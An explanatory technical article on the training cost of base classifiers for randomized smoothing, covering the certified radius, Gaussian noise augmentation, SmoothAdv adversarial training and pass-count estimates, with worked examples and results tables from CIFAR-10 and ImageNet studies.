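# The training cost of classifiers for randomized smoothing

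## Randomized smoothing and how its training cost is counted

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, into a second classifier with a provable guarantee: its answer for a given image cannot change unless someone alters the image by more than a computed amount. An attacker can usually find a change to an image that is too slight for a person to notice but makes a neural network return a wrong category. Researchers call such a change an adversarial perturbation. Most early defenses were empirical, meaning that they resisted the attacks their inventors had tried, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Certified defenses come with a proof, but the proofs required a detailed analysis of the network's internals, which nobody had made feasible for large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial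 Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that later work on smoothing builds on. At that time no other certified defense had worked on ImageNet, the standard benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 categories.

Randomized smoothing does not require analyzing the network's internals because it only queries the network. Its guarantee is only as strong as the network's accuracy on images with heavy random noise, and the network gains that accuracy in training. The simplest training method adds noise to each image once and takes about as much compute as ordinary training. Methods that yield stronger guarantees run the network on each image several times, and sometimes dozens of times, in every training step.

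### The smoothed classifier and its certified radius

The construction uses two classifiers. The base classifier, f, is the ordinary neural network, which takes an image and returns a class. The smoothed classifier, g, has no weights of its own. To classify an image x, it adds random noise to x many times over, runs each noisy copy through f, and returns the class that comes back most often. The noise is Gaussian: every color value of every pixel receives its own random number from a bell curve centered on zero. The standard deviation of that curve, σ, is the noise level. In symbols,

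g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so σ = 0.5 means typical disturbances of half the full brightness range.

Suppose that f returns its most frequent class on noisy copies of x with probability pA, and the runner-up class with probability pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer for every altered image within a distance

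R = σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

of x. This R is the certified radius. It measures distance in the ℓ2 sense: square the change in each pixel value, add up the squares, and take the root. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. It converts a probability into a position on the curve, namely the point below which that share of the curve lies. Half the curve lies below zero, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0; nine tenths of it lies below 1.28, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28.

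If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64. On the usual scale of 255 brightness levels, an attacker staying within this radius could change a single pixel value by about 163 levels, or a hundred values by about 16 levels each, and g would provably give the same answer.

The two-class case shows why the formula needs no knowledge of the network's internals. Suppose an attacker shifts the image by some δ, and we know only that f returns class A on at least a fraction pA of the noisy copies of the original image. Cohen and colleagues found that, of all the classifiers consistent with that fact, the one that does worst around the shifted image has a flat decision boundary at right angles to the shift. For this classifier, the share of noisy copies that still go to class A is Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the shift. In the example, a shift of 0.25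 lowers the share from 90% to about 78%, a shift of 0.5 lowers it to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to one half, where class A loses its majority. No one can prove a larger radius without knowing more about f, because the worst-case classifier's majority class changes just beyond R. A real network may well tolerate shifts larger than R, so the certified radius is a lower bound on its robustness.

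When all the remaining probability goes to the runner-up, as in the example, pB = 1 − pA and the formula shortens to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). Evaluating it for a few values shows what a training method has to achieve:

| pA | R at σ = 0.25 | R at σ = 0.5 | R at σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.58 | 1.16 | 2.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.77 | 1.55 | 3.09 |

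At a fixed noise level, raising pA from 0.9 to 0.99 nearly doubles the radius. Better training raises pA by making the base classifier correct on a larger share of noisy copies. The table also shows a larger radius at higher σ for the same pA, but heavier noise destroys more of the image, so pA falls. Cohen and colleagues measured this tradeoff on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny color photographs in ten categories. Their smoothed classifier labeled 77% of test images correctly at σ = 0.25 and 47% at σ = 1.0.

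### Why the base classifier has to train on noise

The theorem holds for any base classifier, including one trained without noisy images, but such a classifier has poor accuracy on noisy images. The noise is much larger than the perturbations it guards against. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and random noise at σ = 0.5 typically moves it a distance of about 28, more than forty times the radius of 0.64 in the example. In so many dimensions almost no noisy copy lands near the original, and as Cohen and colleagues point out, noisy and natural images then form practically separate populations. Ordinary training uses only natural images, so nothing in it pushes the network to label a noisy picture of a frog "frog."

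A base classifier needs to be both consistent and correct under noise, and one like this can fail at either. If its predictions on noisy copies of an image are spread over several classes, pA is low and the radius is tiny, or no class has a provable majority and the procedure returns no certificate. If it predicts the same class regardless of the image, pA is close to 1 and the radius is large, but the label is usually wrong. For example, a classifier that labeled every image "frog" would have an unlimited radius but 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

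Cohen and colleagues trained on noisy images at the same σ they used for smoothing. They also held the smoothing noise at 0.50 and varied the training noise. Certified accuracy dropped when the levels did not match, and too little training noise, of which clean training is the extreme case, seemed to do more damage than too much. Matching the levels adds to the training cost because it requires a separate training run for each smoothing level. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, still list the dependence on noise training among the practical bottlenecks of smoothing. It raises the training cost, can lower accuracy on clean images, and makes smoothing less appealing as a defense that could otherwise be added to any trained network.

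### Certified accuracy and average certified radius

No one can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it by sampling. The version that Cohen and colleagues introduced guesses the most frequent class from 100 noisy copies of the image. It then uses another 100,000 copies to compute a lower bound on pA, which goes into the short formula. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. Because it relies on sampling, the procedure can report too large a radius, but at the usual setting the chance of this is at most 0.1% for a given image.

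Papers most often summarize their results by certified accuracy at radius r, the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. At r = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. The reported figures are approximate because each certificate has a small risk of error, but Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible. On ImageNet, they reached a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, and 12% at radius 3.0 with σ = 1.0.

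Sampling also limits the radius that can be certified, whatever the network. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on pA stays slightly below 1, and the largest certifiable radius is about 3.8σ. For σ = 0.25 this is just under 1.0, so certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is zero for every network at that noise level. Comparisons between training methods therefore make sense only at the same σ, or over the best σ for each radius.

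Certified accuracy is a curve over radii, and the curves of two methods can cross. For such cases, *MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) proposed a single number, the average certified radius (ACR). It is the mean certified radius over the test set, with a radius of zero for every image that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. For example, if three of four test images are classified correctly with radii of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the fourth is misclassified, the ACR is (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0) / 4 = 0.45. Certified accuracy is then 75% at radius 0.3 and 50% at radius 0.5. The ACR also equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, so gains at any radius raise it. *Average certified radius is a poor metric for randomized smoothing*, cited in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), criticizes the metric.

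### Counting passes

Training a neural network repeats one two-part computation many times. In the forward part, the network turns an input into a score for each class. In the backward part, the training program works back through the layers and computes how the loss, a number that measures the error, would change with each weight. One pass, in the sense used from here on, is one forward and one backward computation of the network on one input. An epoch is one sweep through the whole training set. The cost of a training run is then

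passes = training images × epochs × passes per image,

where the last factor counts the passes that each image receives in one epoch.

Training methods for smoothing differ most in the last factor, passes per image. A method that processes several noisy copies of each image needs at least one pass for each copy. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) note in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* that their method evaluates the network m times for m noise samples per image, which takes a lot of computation when m is large. When two methods train the same network on the same images for the same number of epochs, the first two factors cancel, and the ratio of passes per image predicts the slowdown factor, which is the training time of one method divided by that of a named baseline. The number of epochs can differ, however. Zhai and colleagues trained with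 their own method for 440 epochs on CIFAR-10 and with the baselines for 150, which alone multiplies the count by almost three.

The baseline for what follows is the useful CIFAR-10 run that takes the least computation. Training on the dataset's 50,000 images for 150 epochs, as Salman and colleagues did, with one noisy copy per image takes 50,000 × 150 × 1 = 7.5 million passes. Zhai and colleagues timed such a run at 31.4 seconds per epoch on one NVIDIA P100 graphics processor, or 1.31 hours in all, which is roughly 1,600 passes per second. At that speed, a method with eight passes per image per epoch would need 60 million passes and about ten and a half hours. Training at all four noise levels that Cohen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would multiply the passes and hours by four for either method.

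Pass counts are suited to comparing methods on the same dataset and network, and they mislead when either changes. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and Salman and colleagues trained on it for 90 epochs, so a run with one noisy copy per image takes about 115 million passes, some fifteen times the CIFAR-10 figure. But each ImageNet pass processes a much larger image through a different network, with 50 layers instead of the 110 used for CIFAR-10, so the ratio of training times could be far from fifteen.

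Even on a single dataset, the rule omits several things that affect training time. Loading, cropping and flipping images takes time that does not grow with the number of noisy copies. If this work took a fifth of each epoch at one copy per image, doubling the passes would make the epoch 1.8 times as long, not twice as long. Training time also grows less than proportionally with the number of copies if the original batch left part of the graphics processor idle, because the processor computes many inputs in parallel. The implementation matters too. Salman and colleagues warn that their training procedure is inefficient as written, image by image, and that an efficient program must process all the images of a batch at once.

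Memory can have the opposite effect. The backward part needs the intermediate results of the forward part, and the memory they take up grows with the number of copies in the batch. Once they no longer fit on the processor, the program has to split the batch or spread it over more machines.

Some methods need only forward passes, which take less computation than full passes. Salman and colleagues describe one that estimates the direction of an attack from the network's outputs under noise. It saves time and memory, but the attacks it produced were weak, and the researchers used full passes for their main experiments.

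The count also excludes certification, which happens after training and takes longer the more images are certified. Cohen and colleagues made 100,000 noisy predictions per image, using only forward passes. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on a single GPU, regardless of how they had trained the network.

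## Gaussian augmentation: one noisy copy per image

Training a base classifier as usual, but on noisy images, is the way to prepare it for noise that takes the least compute. Cohen and colleagues took this method, called Gaussian augmentation, from an earlier smoothing defense by Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues, and gave an argument for why it should work.

### The training step

Each training step loads a batch of images, applies the usual random crops and flips, adds fresh Gaussian noise at level σ, and runs the network on the noisy images. The loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is 0.01 when that probability is 0.99, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. The backward computation and the weight update are the same as in standard training.

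Each epoch adds new noise to every image, so a run of 150 epochs trains the network on 150 different noisy versions of each image and never on the clean one.

Image classifiers normally standardize their input by subtracting each color channel's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and the guarantee depends on whether the noise is added before or after this step. Cohen and colleagues added the noise first and made standardization the first layer of the network, so σ and the certified radius both refer to the original pixel values. The channel standard deviations on CIFAR-10 are about 0.2, so noise of σ = 0.5 added after standardization would amount to only about 0.1 in pixel values.

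### The argument for noisy cross-entropy

For each training image xᵢ with label cᵢ, the smoothed classifier needs the base classifier f to return cᵢ on as many noisy copies as possible. Cohen and colleagues therefore set out to maximize the sum, over all training images, of

log P(f(xᵢ + ε) = cᵢ).

Gradient-based training cannot optimize this quantity directly. The classifier is either right or wrong on each noisy copy, and a tiny change to the weights usually doesn't change the result, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Cohen and colleagues replaced the right-or-wrong result with the softmax probability of the correct class, which varies smoothly with the weights. This probability is the exponential of the correct class's score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the class scores. If s is the probability on a noisy copy, the objective becomes approximately log E[s], where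 E is the average over the noise.

The remaining step uses Jensen's inequality. Since the logarithm curves downward, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms:

log E[s] ≥ E[log s].

The right-hand side is the negative noisy cross-entropy, so minimizing the training loss raises a lower bound on the softmax version of the objective.

This inequality is also why one noisy copy per image is enough. The gradient of E[log s] is an average of the gradients for individual copies, so the gradient from a single random copy is correct on average, and the errors even out over many steps. The logarithm of an average does not split up this way, so approximating log E[s] would require averaging the probabilities of several copies before taking the logarithm, with one pass for each copy.

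In *Regularizing Deep Neural Networks by Noise*, Noh, You and colleagues (2017) studied this trade-off for noise inside the network, such as dropout, which switches off random units during training. They found that using several noise samples per training example gives a tighter lower bound. *Multi-Sample Dropout for Accelerated Training and Better Generalization* (2019) states that the bound with M + 1 samples is at least as tight as the bound with M. Its method repeats only a small part of the forward computation for each sample, but smoothing noise enters at the input, so every additional copy has to go through the whole network.

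### Where the approximation is loose

Suppose there are two classes, and consider how three networks might treat ten noisy copies of one image:

| Probability of the correct class | Noisy cross-entropy, −E[log s] | −log E[s] | Copies classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 on all ten | 0.67 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 0.49 on all ten | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.99 on nine, 0.001 on one | 0.70 | 0.12 | 9 |

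The training losses are nearly equal, yet the shares of correct copies are 100%, 0% and 90%. The softmax approximation accounts for the difference between the networks at 0.51 and 0.49, because a small change in probability reverses the hard vote on every copy. The Jensen step accounts for the high loss of the network with one bad copy. Its average probability is 0.89, but the one confident mistake has a loss of 6.9, which dominates the mean loss. The Jensen gap is zero when the network gives the same output for every copy and grows as its outputs vary more with the noise.

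The softmax average can lie above or below the true share of correct copies, so noisy cross-entropy does not strictly bound the log-likelihood of the smoothed classifier. A low loss still guarantees that most noisy copies are classified correctly, because every misclassified copy has a loss of at least 0.69. If an image's average loss is 0.07, at least 90% of its noisy copies are classified correctly.

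Even an exact log-likelihood would be an imperfect training objective for certification. Raising pA from 0.9 to 0.99 nearly doubles the certified radius but increases the log-likelihood by only 0.10, whereas raising the correct class's probability from 0.1 to 0.2 increases it by 0.69 and certifies nothing. Cohen and colleagues suspected that training could do better by maximizing certified accuracy at a chosen radius, and *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) lists four later methods designed to increase the radius.

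### One pass per image, one model per noise level

Gaussian augmentation replaces each clean image with one noisy copy, so it needs one forward and backward pass per image per epoch, as standard training does. The only extra work is generating and adding the noise, which takes 3,072 random numbers and as many additions for a CIFAR-10 image. This is very little computation compared with a forward and backward pass through 110 layers, so the slowdown factor relative to standard training should be close to 1 for the same number of epochs.

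Gaussian augmentation does require more training runs, because each smoothing level needs its own network and no single level works well at every radius. In Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the model with σ = 0.12 had the best ordinary accuracy, 83%, but could not certify any predictions at radius 0.5. The best certified accuracy at that radius was 43%, with σ = 0.5. At radius 1.5, the σ = 0.5 model's certified accuracy fell to 8%, compared with 14% for σ = 1.0. To cover the whole range, they trained four models on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, where each run took about three days on four GPUs.

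*Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) adds a second neural network that selects the smoothing noise level for each image, instead of using one fixed level for all of them. This second network also needs training.

### When training on noise helps

Noise training improves smoothed classifiers on the standard image benchmarks, but the Jensen argument doesn't show that it must do so on all data. Pal and Sulam (2023), in *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, proved that it can hurt them on some data. They considered two classes, inputs from a bounded region, and a learner that finds the best possible classifier for its training data. With clean training, this learner picks the more probable class at each point. With training noise of level α, it does the same after averaging the class probabilities over the noise. Smoothing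 then takes a majority vote over the classifier's predictions under noise of level β. They compared the error rates on unattacked inputs.

The effect of noise training depends on what Pal and Sulam call the interference distance, the distance between separate regions of the same class. When the regions are far apart, noise training hurts. A point on the edge of a ball has fewer than half of its noisy copies inside the ball, so averaging over noise shrinks an isolated round region. Noise training shrinks the region, and smoothing then shrinks it further. Pal and Sulam proved that training noise always raises the error for spherical regions and noise spread evenly over a ball, as long as both noise levels stay below the interference distance. They also proved an upper limit on the added error for regions of any shape. This limit rises with both α and β, and the spherical case shows that no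 better general limit exists without further assumptions about the data.

When the regions are close together, noise training can rescue the smoothed classifier. A version of their one-dimensional example shows how:

- Class 1 occupies the stretches from 0 to 1 and from 1.5 to 2.5 on a line. Class 0 occupies the rest, including the gap, and the inputs fall evenly between 0 and 2.5.
- Smoothing with even noise of up to 2.1 in either direction looks at a window 4.2 wide. Class 1 fills at most 2 of that, so it never wins the vote. The smoothed classifier answers class 0 everywhere and gets 80% of the inputs wrong.
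- Training first with noise of up to 0.6 in either direction changes the base classifier. Around any point in the gap, class 1 fills 0.7 of a window 1.2 wide, so the classifier now assigns the gap to class 1.
- Class 1 then forms a single stretch of length 2.5, long enough to win the smoothed vote at every point inside it. Only the gap comes out wrong, which is 20% of the inputs.

If the gap were wider than 0.6, this training noise would not fill it, and the smoothed classifier would gain nothing.

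Pal and Sulam checked the theory on synthetic images of circles scattered over a square. With the circles at least 3 units apart, noise training did not help at any smoothing level they tried. With smaller separations, it began to help as the smoothing noise grew. They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, at finely spaced noise levels between 0 and 1. Training with some noise always lowered the smoothed classifier's error. They took this as a sign that natural images have a small interference distance, but they had no efficient way to measure that distance on real data, so practitioners cannot yet use the theory to decide in advance whether to train on noise.

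In these experiments, the best training noise did not always equal the smoothing noise. This seems to conflict with the finding of Cohen and colleagues that a mismatch lowers certified accuracy, but the two teams measured different things. Pal and Sulam's error rate corresponds to certified accuracy at radius zero, and their theory does not cover larger radii. Tuning the training noise takes one training run per candidate level. The smoothing noise is applied only after training, so the same networks can be used for every smoothing level, and ten candidates would take ten runs however many smoothing levels are tested.

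Accuracy can also fall because noise makes the training data harder to fit. *Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) shows that training with noise shrinks the set of functions that can fit the training set. The resulting classifier is less expressive, although its accuracy on new images is closer to its accuracy on the training images.

### Shrinking decision regions and uneven class accuracy

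Smoothing affects some classes more than others. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020) studied the decision region of a class, the set of inputs that receive its label. They proved that with c classes in d dimensions, a ball-shaped region of radius R disappears once the noise level σ exceeds R√(c/d). Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 all fit in a ball of radius √d/2. Certification compares one class with all the others combined, so c = 2 and the threshold is about 0.71 for images of any size. A class whose region stayed inside that ball could not receive a certificate above that noise level.

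Cohen and colleagues certified CIFAR-10 images at σ = 1.0, so the regions of networks trained on noise must extend well beyond the ball that holds the images. This is plausible, since noise at that level typically moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 55, twice the radius of the ball. Regions that extend without limit in some directions do not vanish, but Mohapatra and colleagues proved that they too recede if a sufficiently narrow cone contains them. On CIFAR-10, a cone is narrow enough if it opens less than about 83 degrees from its axis, so even a cone that is almost a half-space can qualify.

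Smoothing shrinks the decision regions of compact classes, and the effect is severe without noise training. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a network trained without noise had class accuracies from 78% to 96%. After smoothing at σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had zero accuracy, while one had 98%. Noise training pushes the boundaries of compact classes outward, but this offsets only part of the shrinkage. When training and smoothing both used σ = 0.12, the classifier recognized 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. When both used σ = 1.0, it recognized 22% of cats and 68% of ships.

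Mohapatra and colleagues also tested whether more noisy copies per image would close the gap. They averaged the cross-entropy over 10, 25 or 50 copies instead of using one. Averaging losses in this way estimates the same Jensen bound more precisely, but does not tighten it as averaging probabilities would. The table gives the accuracy of the worst and the best CIFAR-10 class, in percent:

| Noisy copies per image | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
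|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 / 94 | 55 / 90 | 46 / 84 | 22 / 73 |
| 10 | 76 / 96 | 68 / 92 | 51 / 84 | 28 / 74 |
| 25 | 78 / 96 | 65 / 93 | 52 / 81 | 27 / 72 |
| 50 | 68 / 97 | 48 / 84 | 0 / 87 | 3 / 64 |

For the same number of epochs, training on ten noisy copies of each image takes ten times as many passes as training on one. Using ten copies raised the accuracy of the worst class by 13 points at σ = 0.25, but by only 6 at σ = 1.0, where the imbalance between classes is greatest. Going from 10 copies to 25 changed little. With 50 copies, the worst class had lower accuracy than with one copy at every noise level except σ = 0.12. Adding copies does not change the expected loss, so the drop at 50 may reflect an optimization problem. Mohapatra and colleagues interpreted it as evidence of a more basic fault in noise augmentation, and recommended limiting σ and fitting the augmentation to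 the geometry of the data.

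## Adversarial training of smoothed classifiers: attack steps times noise samples

Gaussian augmentation trains the network on random noise, while adversarial training prepares it for an attacker who looks for the most harmful change to an image. Each training step searches near every image for a change that raises the loss, then trains the network on the changed image with the correct label. For ordinary networks, this is an empirical defense that comes with no proof. Salman and colleagues used it to train base classifiers for smoothing, with the search aimed at the smoothed classifier, and called the method SmoothAdv. Adversarial training increases pA, but the guarantee still comes from Cohen and colleagues' certification procedure, which runs unchanged on the trained network.

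The search for an adversarial example takes several steps, and each step runs the network on several noisy copies of the image, so the extra computation grows with the number of steps times the number of copies.

### Attacking the averaged probability

As in the argument for noisy cross-entropy, the attack replaces each vote of the base classifier with the softmax probability of the correct class. Write this probability as F_y(x) for an image x with label y. SmoothAdv searches for

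x̂ = the image x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ρ that maximizes −log E[F_y(x′ + ε)].

ε is the smoothing noise, E is the average over that noise, and ρ is the attack radius (written ε in the papers), the largest change the search may make to the image. Salman and colleagues found that images that do well on this objective also tend to fool the smoothed classifier that counts votes.

Cohen and colleagues suggested a similar objective, the average loss −E[log F_y(x′ + ε)], but found attacks that used it ineffective. The two objectives differ only in whether the logarithm is taken before or after averaging. The previous section used the gap between them to judge a training loss. In an attack, the gap changes which image the search returns.

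Suppose there are two classes, and the search can reach two altered images, A and B. On ten noisy copies of A, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 nine times and 0.0001 once. On ten noisy copies of B, it gives 0.45 every time. The average loss is 0.93 for A and 0.80 for B, so a search that maximizes the average loss returns A. The smoothed classifier still gets A right, with nine votes out of ten. The SmoothAdv objective is 0.12 for A and 0.80 for B, so a search that maximizes it returns B, where the correct class loses all ten votes.

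The gradients show the same difference. If s₁, …, sₘ are the correct-class probabilities on m noisy copies, then

∇(−log of the mean of the sᵢ) = Σ wᵢ ∇(−log sᵢ), with wᵢ = sᵢ / (s₁ + … + sₘ).

SmoothAdv weights each copy's loss gradient in proportion to the probability that the network still gives the correct class on that copy, while the average loss gives every copy the same weight, 1/m. On image A, the one misclassified copy has a weight of 0.1 under the average loss and about 0.00001 under SmoothAdv. Raising the loss further on a misclassified copy doesn't change its vote, and SmoothAdv concentrates the attack on the copies that the network still classifies correctly. It requires no extra computation, because both objectives use the same network outputs.

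Salman and colleagues also considered a sharper softmax, which multiplies the class scores by a factor above 1 and so comes closer to counting votes. They expected the best attacks under it to be stronger but harder to find, and left the question open.

### One training step

For each image in a batch, the program does the following:

1. It draws m noise vectors at level σ.
2. It adds each vector to the current version of the image, runs the m copies through the network, and averages the m correct-class probabilities. From the negative logarithm of this average, it computes the gradient with respect to the image.
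3. It changes the image according to that gradient and keeps the total change within the attack radius. Steps 2 and 3 run T times.
4. It adds the same m noise vectors to the final altered image, computes the cross-entropy on each copy with the correct label, and updates the weights.

The gradient in step 2 is a biased estimate because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true average. The error shrinks as m grows. At m = 1, the average contains a single probability, so the SmoothAdv gradient equals the gradient of the ordinary loss on one noisy copy. The choice of objective therefore affects the search only when m is at least 2.

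The program reuses the same noise in every attack step and in the weight update. Salman and colleagues describe this as a way to stabilize the attack. With fixed noise, all T steps try to maximize the same function, whereas fresh noise would change the function after every step. Reuse also means that the network trains on the same noisy copies that the attack made difficult. Reusing the noise does not save any passes, because the image changes at each step and its copies have to go through the network again.

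The weight update in step 4 uses the average loss again, taking the logarithm separately for each copy. By Jensen's inequality, this loss is at least as large as the quantity that the attack raised, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on that quantity.

### Two ways to take a step

Salman and colleagues tried two attacks for step 3. One, projected gradient descent (PGD), moves the image a fixed distance along the gradient at each step and, if the image leaves the ball of radius ρ around the original, projects it back onto the ball. They set the step length to 2ρ/T. With ρ = 0.5 and T = 10, each step has length 0.1, so the ten steps could cover twice the distance to the edge of the ball, which leaves room to move along the edge. With T = 1, the single step overshoots the edge, and the projection returns the image to it.

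The other attack, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), looks for the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong instead of the most harmful image within a fixed distance. The gradient sets only the direction of the change. The length of the change shrinks by a small factor if the current image already fools the classifier and grows by the same factor if not. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues designed DDN to need few gradient computations (*Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, 2018). On MNIST, its perturbations after 100 steps were within 5% of the size that the older Carlini-Wagner attack reached after 54,007 steps. DDN placed first among untargeted attacks in a NeurIPS 2018 competition, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019).

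SmoothAdv uses DDN with only 2 to 10 steps. Salman and colleagues started with a perturbation of length 1 and changed the length by 5% per step, so it lies between about 0.90 and 1.10 after two steps and between about 0.60 and 1.63 after ten. The attack radius ρ caps this length, so a radius well above these values has no effect. In the ImageNet results, raising ρ from 2 to 4 changes the accuracy of DDN-trained models little, but it lowers the ordinary accuracy of the PGD-trained model at σ = 0.25 from 56% to 49%.

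In both cases, ρ starts at zero and rises to its full value over the first ten epochs. This gives the network time to learn to classify noisy images before the attack reaches full strength.

### Deriving the pass count

Each attack step runs m noisy copies forward and backward through the network, which is m passes. T steps take T × m passes. The weight update takes another m. The cost of SmoothAdv is therefore

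passes per image = (T + 1) × m.

The count weights all passes equally, although the attack needs only the gradient with respect to the image. If the program skips the weight gradients during the attack, those passes can take somewhat less compute than the ones in the weight update.

At the largest settings Salman and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, T = 10 attack steps and m = 8 noise samples, each image takes 11 × 8 = 88 passes per epoch, 80 for the attack and 8 for the weight update. This is 88 times as many as Gaussian augmentation takes. At the speed Zhai and colleagues measured, a run of 150 epochs for one noise level and one attack radius would take about 115 hours, or nearly five days. Salman and colleagues say only that their own CIFAR-10 runs took from a few hours to a few days.

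The m noisy copies can run in parallel, but they all take up memory at once. The T attack steps must run one after another, because each step starts from the image that the previous one produced, but extra steps need no additional memory. With a batch of 256 images and m = 8, the processor has to hold the intermediate results for 2,048 noisy images at once, whether T is 2 or 10.

For ImageNet, Salman and colleagues reduced both factors, using a single noise sample (m = 1) with either one PGD step or two DDN steps, which takes 2 or 3 passes per image. Their reported training times range from two days for Gaussian augmentation to six for SmoothAdv, a ratio roughly in line with 3 passes per image. Even these short attacks raised the best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%.

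With m = 1 and one PGD step, the program adds noise to an image, finds the direction in which a small change would most increase the loss on that noisy image, moves the original image a distance ρ in that direction, and trains on the result with the same noise added.

### What more noise samples buy

Salman and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with m = 1, 2, 4 and 8 noise samples and plotted the best certified accuracy for each m at every radius. Models trained with more samples tended to have higher certified accuracy. The plot takes the best model over all attacks, step counts, noise levels and attack radii, so it does not show the effect of m at a fixed setting or how much compute each gain takes.

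The individual results are more informative. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for PGD training with σ = 0.25 and ρ = 1.0, next to Gaussian augmentation at the same noise level:

| T | m | Passes per image | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 1 | 1 | 75 | 60 | 43 | 27 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 64 | 59 | 53 | 45 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 68 | 61 | 55 | 46 |
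| 2 | 4 | 12 | 72 | 64 | 56 | 46 |
| 2 | 8 | 24 | 73 | 65 | 56 | 46 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 63 | 56 | 51 | 46 |
| 10 | 2 | 22 | 70 | 61 | 54 | 46 |
| 10 | 4 | 44 | 72 | 65 | 56 | 48 |
| 10 | 8 | 88 | 74 | 67 | 57 | 47 |

(The paper labels some of these runs PGD in one place and DDN in another. PGD is almost certainly right, because their accuracy depends strongly on ρ even at values that DDN could not reach in two steps.)

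The first three passes raise certified accuracy at radius 0.75 from 27% to 45%, and the remaining 85 add two points. Using fewer samples mainly lowers accuracy at small radii. With T = 2, going from eight samples to one lowers ordinary accuracy by nine points, and certified accuracy by three points at radius 0.5 and one point at radius 0.75.

The table also shows that, at this setting, extra noise samples improve accuracy more than extra attack steps for similar compute. Two steps and four samples take twelve passes and give 72% ordinary accuracy and 56% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. Ten steps and one sample take eleven passes and give 63% and 51%. At eight samples, going from two steps to ten almost quadruples the passes and raises certified accuracy by one or two points. Each row is a single training run, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

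At larger noise, using more noise samples can lower certified accuracy at large radii. With σ = 0.5, ρ = 1.0 and T = 10, going from one sample to eight raised ordinary accuracy from 55% to 64% but lowered certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 18% to 14%. Raising the attack radius ρ from 0.25 to 2.0, with σ = 0.5, T = 2 and m = 1, had the opposite effect. It lowered ordinary accuracy from 64% to 47% and raised certified accuracy at radius 1.75 from 10% to 23%.

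This suggests that a single sample makes the attack harsher on the copy it targets. With m = 1, the attack only has to find a change that harms one noisy copy, and the network then trains on that same copy. With m = 8, one change has to harm eight copies at once, so it harms each less. If so, part of the difference between m = 1 and m = 8 comes from the effective strength of the attack, which a trainer could also adjust through ρ without adding passes, though each new value of ρ requires another training run.

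Some runs with many samples also failed. Three PGD runs with four or eight samples ended with about 10% accuracy at every radius that the noise level allows, no better than giving every image the same label. A DDN run with T = 10, m = 8, σ = 0.25 and ρ = 1.0 did not collapse, but it certified only 40% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the same run with four samples. Plots of the best model at each radius leave out such runs, although these runs use as much compute as the successful ones.

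Eight samples are few for estimating the gradient of the smoothed classifier. When Salman and colleagues tested trained models, their attack grew stronger as they increased the number of samples to about 128. With one sample, it was weaker than an ordinary PGD attack on the base classifier. Training with T = 10 and m = 128 would take 1,408 passes per image, about sixteen times as many as the largest setting they trained with.

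### Cheaper attacks that gave weaker results

Attacking the base classifier directly, without noise, would avoid most of this computation because the attack would take T passes instead of T × m. If the weight update still uses m noisy copies, the total falls from T × m + m passes to T + m, or from 88 to 18 at T = 10 and m = 8.

Salman and colleagues tested two versions of this idea on CIFAR-10. One trains on the attacked images unchanged, and the other adds Gaussian noise to them first. Every method used T = 2, m = 1, and the same four noise levels and four attack radii. At m = 1 all three methods take three passes, so none had an advantage in compute. SmoothAdv gave higher certified accuracy overall.

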